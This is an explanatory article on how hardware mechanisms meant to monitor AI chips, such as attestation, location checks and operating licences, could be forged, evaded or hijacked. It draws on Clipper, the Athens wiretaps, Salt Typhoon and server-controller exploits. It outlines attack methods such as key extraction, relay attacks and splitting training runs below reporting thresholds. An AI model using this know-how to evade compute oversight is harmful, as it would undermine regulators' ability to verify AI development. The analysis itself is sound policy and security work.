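# Can the Hardware That Monitors AI Chips Be Hacked?

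## How a chip reports on itself, and how the report can fail

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, or into the server around it, that reports on the chip's use or limits it. Phones have had such functions for years, including one that stops iPhone owners from installing unauthorised applications. Governments and researchers now want them in AI accelerators, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A state can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for governing hardware on this difference. But the mechanisms are of little use if the people they constrain can feed them false data or switch them off, and they are dangerous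 if an outsider can take them over.

### What governments want to know

The most pressing motive for having chips report on themselves is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has left the exporter, officials have no reliable way to learn who has it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to unauthorised countries indisputable, though nobody knows its volume. The Chip Security Act would require exporters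 to secure their chips with some means of detecting diversion. Congress was negotiating the bill in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

Rules on large training runs are another reason to have chips report on themselves. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Rival states may one day want to limit AI development by treaty, and they would trust each other's self-reported figures even less.

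CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and full statement of the remedy, proposed two functions: "verification", in which a chip's user makes checkable claims about what the chip is doing, and "operating licences", without which the chip would not run. Ansari has since sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some, such as cloud billing records and on-site inspections, need nothing from the chip. The table lists the main mechanisms that rely on the chip.

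| Mechanism | How it would work | Purpose | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip answers timed signals from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Finding smuggled chips | Near-term in software; a hardened hardware version needs research |
| Identity and registry | Each chip has a unique identifier, and a registry follows it from factory to scrap | Knowing who holds which chip | Near-term |
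| Compute metering | Counters on the chip add up its operations | Checking reports of large training runs | Needs research |
| Workload attestation | A protected part of the chip vouches for the software, data or safety tests in a run | Checking rules without seeing the model | Needs research |
| Limits on clusters | The chip exchanges data at high speed only with a restricted set of other chips | Preventing unapproved large training runs | Speculative on the chip itself |
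| Operating licence | The chip slows or stops when its licence runs out | Disabling smuggled or misused chips | Needs research; politically speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that a treaty would rely most on metering and hardware-enforced limits, which are among the least mature mechanisms listed. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could harden the necessary features in 18 months to four years. But all the mechanisms depend on someone far away being sure that a message came from a real chip running the right software.

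### Attestation, step by step

In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. It sends the statement to a remote party, called the verifier, which decides whether to believe it. The common vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document published by the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator widely used for AI training, is a good example because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the chip's closed design from the outside.

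The process begins when the chip powers on and starts to load its firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip or controller and usually carries its maker's signature. Something has to check the firmware, and that checker has to be checked in turn. The chain ends at the root of trust, the small part of a device on which all its other security checks depend and which nothing else in the device checks. Designers often put it in read-only memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that an attacker cannot rewrite such code but the maker cannot repair it either, and advises keeping it as small as possible.

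Secure boot starts from the root of trust, and each stage checks the maker's signature on the next before handing over control. In the H100, a small internal processor starts early, checks Nvidia's signatures on the next pieces of firmware, and only then launches the processor that manages the rest of the chip.

Alongside these checks the device keeps a record. It measures each piece of software, which means that it computes a hash, a short number that comes out differently if anything in the software changes. A trusted platform module, a security chip found in many servers and personal computers, folds each new measurement *m* into a running register *r*:

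*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Later software can add to the register, but it cannot restore an earlier value to hide what ran before unless the system restarts. The record matters because secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old firmware version with a known vulnerability. A verifier who sees the measurements can refuse the old version.

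Next the device signs the record with its attestation key, the private key that makes its attestations believable. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture, and the attestation key derives from a hierarchy of identities embedded in the silicon. Gu and colleagues could not settle which of two internal processors does the signing, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. Which one signs makes no difference to security if both are sound, but the uncertainty shows how little an outsider can confirm about the part of the chip that matters most.

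A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. To link the key to a real chip, the maker issues a certificate vouching that the private half exists only inside a device it built. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the maker. It also checks that the statement is fresh, typically by sending the chip a random number that the statement must include, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an arrangement in which the company publishes these approved "golden" values and offers a remote service that compares the measurements with them and returns a verdict.

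Nvidia can therefore make the chip, vouch for its key, write the approved list and decide whether the report passes. This is not a problem for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but the report offers little assurance to a foreign government that suspects Nvidia, or suspects that Washington has influence over it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues more generally that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier rather than removing the need for it.

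Measurements taken at start-up do not protect software once it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, is meant to keep that code and its data safe even from the machine's owner. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that TEEs on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which made them a poor fit for large training runs. That has begun to change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that encrypts the links between the chips as well as their links to the main processor. However, a frontier training run still involves thousands of chips, and a verifier would need to account for all of them.

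Attestation identifies only the software that the device measured. If a device measures its firmware but not the AI model, the attestation provides no evidence about the model. An ordinary attestation also doesn't include the chip's location or a count of its operations. Those claims require another mechanism, such as a timed reply or a meter, whose output the chip then signs. If the attestation key leaks, none of these claims can be trusted.

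### When the owner is the attacker

Chipmakers built these features for cloud computing. A TEE lets a bank that rents accelerators, for example, keep its data from the cloud company's staff and other customers. The threat model, which defines the attackers a system is and isn't meant to withstand, is already demanding. In the H100's threat model, according to Gu and colleagues, the attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic between the main processor and the accelerator, rewrite firmware, or pull the card out of the machine.

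Two exclusions in that threat model are a problem for a regulator. The first covers sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. A cloud company would also risk its reputation by attacking a customer this way. But in export control, one firm may own, operate and use the chip, which contains a secret the firm must not learn. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different threat model, in which the users themselves could be attackers. Such an owner can work in private for years and, if it has bought thousands of chips, can ruin a few while learning.

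The second exclusion is availability. Confidential computing does not promise that the machine will keep running, because whoever controls the host can always switch it off. A cloud customer notices at once and complains. When a monitor stops reporting, the cause may be evasion, but it may also be a broken chip, a network fault, or a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst whenever slow replies leave a chip's position in doubt. Extending that rule to chips that stop reporting would remove an easy way to evade monitoring, but it would also cause false alarms against honest owners.

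Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only devices on its own premises. A regulator checking exported chips does not have that option. CNAS argues for using these features but concedes that commercial versions are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

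### Three kinds of failure

An attacker can forge a monitoring system's report, disable or mislead the monitor, or take it over and use it against the chip's owner.

The most direct way to make a report fail is to forge it. Suppose a company buys 500 accelerators for a data centre in an approved country. Its engineers extract the attestation keys, load them into ordinary computers in the same building, and sell the accelerators abroad. The computers then answer every location check on time, with valid signatures. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, treat key extraction by someone with physical access as a real weakness of current location checks, and the TEE.fail attack of 2025 extracted such keys from commercial server processors. Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified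 chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. In a relay attack, which is closely related to forgery, the attacker passes off a genuine device's answer as the answer of another device.

A monitor can also work as designed and still miss the activity it is meant to detect. If a rule required a report of any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer could divide one large run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the threshold. Every meter would give a correct reading, and no report would be sent. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup>. Software that tries to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but Ansari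 found no systematic test against users who disguise their work. The Malaysian smuggler did something similar without touching the electronics, by letting inspectors see real chips in a real building. Cruder methods of evasion include cutting the monitor's network connection.

In a takeover, the victim is the chip's owner. Suppose a hospital group runs its diagnostic models on chips whose licences the maker renews every week. Intruders break into the licensing server and cancel the renewals, and within days the chips stop. The maker's own government could do the same with a legal order, which is why Ansari regards remote shutdown as geopolitical leverage that many states would refuse to accept. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even a location-tracking system would immediately become a cybersecurity vulnerability. That claim is too broad, because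 the danger grows with the power of the mechanism, and an intruder can do much less with a chip that only signs replies to a timing signal than with one that obeys a shutdown command. Defending against forgery also makes a takeover harder to detect, since an owner cannot easily inspect a monitor that is sealed against them for signs of an intruder.

### Who might attack, and with what

"Can it be hacked?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on who is trying. Ansari divides likely attackers into three tiers.

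Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to look mostly for logical weaknesses: poorly protected firmware, mistakes in the code that checks a licence, or workloads rearranged to look like something else. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with much of this, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form.

The second tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups that local authorities leave alone. They can attack the hardware itself, though selectively. One method is to infer a secret key from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. Another is to disturb the supply voltage during a security check so that the check goes wrong. Tools for the first method are commercially available, so the boundary with the tier below seems blurred. A company with a billion dollars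 of chips could buy the same equipment, and may be deterred more by fear of getting caught than by lack of means.

States with specialised semiconductor laboratories form the third tier. They can open a chip, probe its internal wiring, rewire its circuits with a focused beam of ions, or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari argues that such work does not scale, because editing thousands of chips one at a time would cost too much. The more serious danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would reach every chip in a production run.

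The argument from scale holds for an off-switch that an attacker must remove from each chip separately. It is weaker for keys, because the difficulty of an attack depends on the verifier's records as well as on the chip. If the verifier checks only that some genuine chip signed the report, an attacker can sign any number of false reports with one stolen key. If the verifier ties every key to a particular chip in a registry, the attacker must extract a new key from each chip, and duplicate identities may reveal the fraud.

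Ansari concludes that protection need not be perfect. It should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, and ensure that tampering by states leaves traces an inspector can find, much as international nuclear inspections do. Engineers call this property tamper evidence. Tamper response is stronger because the device destroys its secrets while someone is opening it, as in proposals for sealed enclosures around AI chips. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, so CNAS recommends it where occasional physical inspections are possible.

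A tamper-evident seal also deters only attackers who mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use an older scale that sorts attackers by how much they mind. At one end, attackers spend little and are very averse to getting caught. In the middle, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. At the far end, which the scale calls openly adversarial contexts, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A regulator would learn from a broken seal that such an owner had opened the chips, but by then the owner could already be using them.

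## The Clipper chip and telephone wiretapping systems

In 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip that would let police listen to its users' calls. As with export control for AI chips, the person holding the device could be the one with the most reason to defeat it. A year later a researcher found a way to bypass the monitoring. The opposite danger is that someone else takes over the monitor, which happened in telephone networks, first in Greece and then in the United States. These telephone cases support the argument against location checks on AI chips better than Clipper does, although critics usually cite Clipper.

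### How Clipper worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls between ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, according to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), a memoir by a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative encryption chip, and the government promised to buy a large number of AT&T's devices if they used the chip. Other manufacturers also had an incentive to use it. US law treated encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but companies could freely export products containing the NSA's chip.

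The chip, called Clipper, gave the public a strong cipher named Skipjack and gave the police a way to read what the cipher protected. Officials called the arrangement key escrow. Each chip left the factory with its own secret "unit key", and two federal agencies each held one half of a copy, so that neither could use it alone. For every call, the two chips encrypted the conversation with a fresh session key of 80 bits. The sender's chip also produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of 128 bits that travelled with the call. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes its structure, which can be written as

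*field* = E<sub>F</sub>( *ID* ‖ E<sub>U</sub>(*K*) ‖ *c* )

Here *ID* is the chip's 32-bit serial number, *K* is the session key, and E<sub>U</sub> is encryption under the unit key. The last part, *c*, is a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the chip computed from the session key and other details of the session. The chip then encrypted the whole block under a "family key" that all compatible chips shared.

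Police with a warrant would record the call and its access field. They would use the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number, which they would take to the two agencies. Each agency would give them half of the unit key. They would combine the halves to decrypt the session key, then use the session key to decrypt the call.

All this depended on the sender transmitting a correct field, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that looked valid. But it could check only the 16-bit checksum. It did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could not verify that the 80 encrypted bits contained the right session key.

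### The flaw that Blaze found

The NSA gave Blaze a prototype of a related product, a plug-in computer card that used the same kind of access field, and agreed to let him publish what he found. He worked through the card's ordinary software interface, without opening the hardware or attacking the cipher. The obvious tricks failed, because the card rejected both a field from an earlier session and a field in which he had changed a single bit.

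A 16-bit checksum, however, has only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values. Any random string of 128 bits therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing as a valid field. A sender could try random strings on their own card until one passed, which would take 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per attempt:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

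Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the false field and decrypt the message normally. Police who intercepted the message would find random bits in place of the serial number and session key, so they would have no serial number to give the escrow agencies.

A 42-minute wait ruled the method out for telephone calls, which were Clipper's original purpose and, Blaze thought, perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The wait mattered much less for email, fax and stored files, and Blaze built a working version for encrypted files that ran the search in the background. Two parties who both wanted to avoid monitoring could skip the search. Each could give their own chip a field which that chip had generated, so neither had to send one to the other.

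A longer checksum would have made guessing impractical. At the same speed, one card would need about five years on average to pass a 32-bit check, and about 22 billion years to pass a 64-bit one. But the 128-bit field had no spare room, so a longer checksum would probably have meant redesigning chips, protocols and finished products. Blaze also considered a chip that would destroy itself after receiving too many false fields, but anyone who could inject noise into the line could then have made honest users' chips destroy themselves.

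NIST (1994) replied that the scheme was voluntary and had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications that police could still tap lawfully. The reply was right about users who ran the approved software. But the government had also wanted to stop people from using a strong cipher to hide crimes, and Blaze had shown that people needed little more than modified software to do this. He expected that patches could spread over the internet to users with no special skill.

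Blaze said that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. If anything, they made a user's messages safer by removing the access field as a possible point of attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes mandatory location checks, says instead that Blaze's flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". This is wrong if "access" means listening to other people's calls, as most readers would assume. The flaw let users block police access, which is evidence that owners can evade a monitor, but the Center presents it as evidence that outsiders can break in through one.

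Clipper's database of unit keys posed a danger of that second kind. Anyone who stole both halves of the database and could decrypt the access fields could have read the traffic of every chip listed. In his 2011 memoir, Blaze calls this growing database a very attractive target and counts it among the reasons key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum. Another reason was cost, because Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T, whose Clipper telephones sold for over $1,000 each, was the only company to make a full product with it. The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade, before the database had grown large enough to test the danger.

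### Vodafone Greece, 2004–05

Telephone companies can tap ordinary calls without anything like Clipper, because they can copy a call inside their own exchanges. In Greece, people without a warrant used that ability against the government. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case from parliamentary depositions and technical records.

Between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed software in three exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. They tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Whenever one of these people made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to a "shadow" mobile phone, where the intruders could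 listen. The taps lasted about seven months.

The exchanges came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose wiretapping system had two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied the calls. The other was a management program in which staff entered each warrant, so that an audit could compare the warrants with the taps that were running. A routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the part that copied calls, but Vodafone had never bought the management program, so its exchanges could tap calls without the system that would have kept a record of the taps.

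The intruders' code, equivalent to about 6,500 lines, switched this function on directly. It kept the list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the exchange's memory and removed itself from the lists of running programs that technicians could view. It probably also falsified the checksums that technicians used to check that the software had not changed. If so, the exchange was giving false reports about its own software, which attestation should prevent.

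The intruders accidentally exposed their wiretapping on 24 January 2005, when an update to their code stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange automatically logged the failures, Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in routine copies of the exchange's memory. They told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal four days later, before the police could trace the shadow phones.

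Much of the other evidence disappeared too. A server upgrade erased access logs, Vodafone destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy, and the exchanges had kept their transaction logs for only five days. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible, or whether someone inside the company had helped. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal*, Bellovin (2007) called the importance of logging one of the main lessons, and pointed out that the logs that matter in such a case may have been kept for reasons unrelated to security. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that Blaze drew a broader lesson, that wiretapping interfaces built into a network become inviting targets for abuse.

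### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American carriers to build wiretapping interfaces since 1994. In October 2024 the press reported that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and might have reached their wiretapping systems.

US officials have confirmed less than the news headlines suggested. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had entered the networks of multiple telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The agencies did not say in the statement which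 systems that information came from.

In a briefing the following month, a senior FBI official said the intruders had reached the CALEA systems, which include orders for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). But those systems were one of several targets, and the intruders did not necessarily enter the networks through them. At two of the victims, investigators found that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretapping equipment.

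This conflicts with a popular account of the case. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), from the American privacy group EPIC, described a wide belief that CALEA's requirements had made the attack possible. In the two cases the FBI official described, the intruders were already inside. He did not rule out that they had entered through a wiretapping system somewhere else, but no official source has said that they did. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) still attributed the claim that wiretapping systems had been targeted to press reports.

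Later accounts also suggest that the hackers got in by ordinary means. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that Salt Typhoon had relied more on basic weaknesses than on sophisticated tools, and that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing". *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (CyberScoop, 2026) also reports his estimate that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites former officials who said the group had used SS7, an old signalling protocol with known flaws, for some early reconnaissance but not to get into the American networks. Gallagher reports that the group breached at least nine major US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

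For a spy, the list of wiretap targets can be as useful as the calls, because it shows which agents the other side has discovered. A separate breach in 2026 exposed this kind of information at the FBI. The bureau confirmed that someone had entered an unclassified network through a third party, and the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the affected system recorded whom surveillance targets had contacted, but not the content of their calls, and that the targets' phone numbers had leaked. The notice to Congress named no culprit, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), though China was suspected in press reports. An earlier notice had said that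 the intruders got past the FBI's controls through an internet service provider's equipment.

### Do location checks repeat Clipper?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites Clipper in arguing against the Chip Security Act, the bill on detecting diverted chips, and China has made the same comparison in objecting to Nvidia's H20 chip. The Center argues that the chips covered by the bill would also run in American government, military and industrial systems, and that a hacker who broke the location mechanism could find those chips or use the mechanism to disable them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, rejects the comparison. It describes a check that would locate a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal. The check would read no content, use no secret algorithm, need no new hardware, and leave the data with companies unless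 they found evidence of diversion or tampering.

The point about content is the best of these replies. Clipper existed to make private conversations readable, and the Greek intruders could listen to the prime minister because Vodafone's exchanges already contained a function for copying calls. A timing check has no such function for an intruder to switch on. But data without content can still be worth stealing, like the call records that Salt Typhoon took and the phone numbers leaked from the FBI. Knowing one chip's position to within 50 miles would reveal little, but a foreign intelligence service could use a database of every chip's position and owner to learn how much computing power a military contractor had.

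The reply also describes only what the software is designed to do. In Athens, the intruders went far beyond the wiretapping function and changed the exchange's own programs. How much an intruder could do through location-check software would likewise depend on what else that software could access. If it had full administrative rights over a server, it could access a great deal.

Secrecy matters less than supporters suggest. Clipper's cipher was classified, but the flaw was in the short checksum, and Blaze found it without knowing the cipher, the family key or the checksum formula. A published design might have exposed the problem earlier, because anyone could have done the arithmetic. Secrecy did not keep the Greek intruders out either. Ericsson marked the manual for its wiretap management program confidential, but anyone could find it with a web search. A Greek contractor had also developed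 much of the exchange software for 15 years, so many of its past and present employees had the expertise. For location checks, an open method would improve on Clipper, but the signature on each reply would still come from firmware that Nvidia largely keeps closed.

Company control of the data addresses a concern about government surveillance. Two federal agencies would have held Clipper's keys, whereas under the supporters' plan officials would learn only about suspected diversion. Company control offers much less protection against hackers. Vodafone ran the Greek exchanges, and private carriers run the American wiretapping systems that Salt Typhoon reached. The FBI breach shows that government custody is no safer. Intruders will target whoever holds the records, so collecting little data and deleting it early would help more than changing who holds it. However, deletion can make a breach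 harder to investigate. Missing logs are part of the reason investigators could not identify the Greek intruders.

The Action Fund argues for a software update. A company can repair software after someone finds a flaw, whereas Clipper's 16-bit checksum was fixed in silicon. The Action Fund adds that the chip's owner would control the location software, which should reassure honest owners worried about hidden access. But smugglers who own chips would have the same control, and Clipper does illustrate this problem. Blaze thought Clipper's computer cards were especially easy to abuse because software on the user's own machine controlled access to them.

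Chip monitoring need not repeat Clipper's mistake. Clipper's receiving chip had to validate a field that it could not read, whereas a verifier today checks a signature that is far too long to guess. A smuggler would therefore have to steal a key, mount a relay attack or stop the software from reporting. The smuggler would also have fewer alternatives than Clipper's users, who could choose another cipher. The Center warns that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese chips, but a buyer who smuggles Nvidia's chips presumably does not find the alternatives good enough.

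Critics are right that systems built for monitoring attract intruders, as the Greek case and Salt Typhoon both show. The Greek case suggests that this does not depend on a legal mandate. The decree setting out Greek procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, after the taps had ended. Vodafone's exchanges could copy calls because a supplier had included the function in an upgrade. There is weaker support for the critics' further claim that intruders get in through the monitor itself. Clipper provides no example of this, and in the FBI's account of Salt Typhoon, the intruders got in elsewhere and then looked for the wiretaps.

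On this evidence, a location check alone would add a modest risk of takeover, and a shutdown command on the same channel would add a much larger one. The Action Fund replies that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch. That restriction protects owners only if chipmakers also leave kill switches out of their chips, since Vodafone's wiretap function was dangerous before anyone at the company asked for it.

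## Server management controllers

Nearly every server, including AI servers, already contains a baseboard management controller, which can monitor the server and switch it off. The controller is a small separate computer with its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators use it to manage thousands of machines remotely. It works even when the main processor is off, as long as the server has power. Intruders have attacked these controllers for years, and the history of those attacks is probably the best evidence of how well an always-on monitor would resist attack in an AI data centre.

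### A monitor in every server

The controller measures temperature, voltage and fan speed, according to a SecurityWeek report on official security advice. It also records faults, and administrators can use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or replace its firmware. *nvidia-pcm* (Singh, 2026) describes an additional role in AI servers, where Nvidia's version of the controller sets up the programs that manage the accelerators and monitor the fast links between them.

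A server management controller already has much of what a governance monitor would need: a place in every server, independence from the main operating system, sensors, and a way to send reports. Some monitoring software, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, instead runs on the server's main system, where the owner can more easily interfere with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the controller among the existing parts that engineers could replace with a processor that checks compliance with rules on AI development. In some newer servers, the controller sits on a plug-in module, which would make it fairly easy to replace.

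The controller already reads the server's power use, which can hint at the type of work the accelerators are doing. Petrie and Aarne consider power use hard to falsify without altering the hardware. But they warn that the controller is off the main path for the accelerators' data, so its readings may be easier to fake than those of a processor on that path.

A larger difference is that today's controllers serve the server's owner, who has the administrator password, while a governance monitor would have to resist attacks by that owner. Singh's paper gives an example of what designers can assume when they trust the owner. Nvidia's controller firmware identifies the server model from data in a small memory chip. Singh calls it reasonable to trust that chip in enterprise servers, but says designers should revisit the assumption if attackers might have physical access.

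### The flaw in AMI's firmware

Many server makers buy their controller firmware, MegaRAC, from a company called AMI. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that let an outsider take control without a password.

Administrators who reach the controller over a network have to log in. Software on the server itself can use an internal connection, and MegaRAC could accept requests from that connection without a password. But the firmware identified internal requests by an address in the request, which the sender could write. An outsider could therefore pass off a request as internal and create an administrator account. This class of error is officially called authentication bypass by spoofing.

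Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0, for controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. An intruder could send commands from one controller to the others on the same management network. The intruder could also install malware beneath the server's operating system, restart the server endlessly or damage it physically. An earlier Eclypsium report, *BMC&C*, cites an experiment in which researchers permanently disabled two processors by supplying them with 2.84 volts instead of the specified 1.52.

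SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia among the makers whose machines use AMI's controller firmware, though not all of their products necessarily had the flaw. Eclypsium confirmed it on HPE's Cray XD670, a server for AI training, and on machines from Asus and ASRockRack. HPE and Lenovo published patches. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, also lists several NetApp products.

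In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the flaw. On 25 June CISA (2025) added it to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue. CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation" but named no attackers or victims, so there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against an AI data centre. Eclypsium's internet search had found only about 1,000 controllers that an outsider could reach directly. To attack any others, an intruder would first have needed access to the data centre's internal network or the server itself.

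### Malware that faked its own removal

A case from Iran shows what an intruder can do after getting into a controller. In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported finding malware in the controllers of HP servers, which HP calls iLO. Amnpardaz, which named the malware iLOBleed, had been investigating incidents since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The malware was in the controller's firmware, so it remained when administrators reinstalled the operating system. The attackers used it to wipe the servers' disks and set it to repeat the wipe at intervals.

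The malware also blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, it displayed the usual success messages and wrote matching entries in the log. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the malware also extracted the new version number and displayed it in the right places. HP had redesigned the controller's web page, so the best clue to an infection was a page that didn't match the new design. Amnpardaz warned that the attackers could correct this mistake.

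As with the telephone exchanges in Athens, the infected device falsely reported what software it was running. A regulator who queried such a controller for its firmware version would have seen the expected version.

Most of what the public knows about iLOBleed comes from Amnpardaz, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how they got in. The manufacturer, HPE (2022), confirmed that the flaw existed, but said that it had disclosed and patched it in 2017 and that the next generation of its controller was not affected. An updated server could still be attacked, because on most models an attacker could reinstall an older, vulnerable version. HP's newer servers had a setting to prevent this, but owners had to turn it on.

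### Supermicro's signature check

A controller should reject firmware that its maker has not signed. Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, had such a check, but researchers bypassed it three times. Nvidia's security team found the original flaw, which Supermicro disclosed and patched in January 2025. Binarly, a firmware-security company, then bypassed that patch and the one that followed.

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains the check. An update file consists of several regions, such as the start-up code and the core of the operating system. The controller joins the signed regions end to end, computes a hash, and compares the result with Supermicro's signature:

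*h* = H(*r*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>2</sub> ‖ … ‖ *r*<sub>n</sub>)

The controller mistakenly took the list of regions from the update file itself. An attacker could alter the list so that the hash covered only genuine code, while the controller installed and ran something else. The attacker could do this without stealing the signing key or breaking the cryptography. Blaze had likewise bypassed Clipper without breaking its cipher.

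Supermicro's first patch restricted what the list could contain. In September 2025, Binarly published a way around it and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The next patches failed too, partly because Supermicro had removed some of its earlier restrictions from one product. Ivanov (2026) concludes in *Have you patched?* that the January 2026 patches solved the problem, after more than a year. But he cautions that Supermicro still used the same signing keys, and that on one circuit board it had moved the decisive check out of a protected area, so an attacker with full control of the controller might be able to bypass it.

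That board also had a root of trust, which should have caught the altered firmware when the controller started. But it checked only the first stage of the start-up process, and Binarly's altered operating system ran whether the root of trust was on or off.

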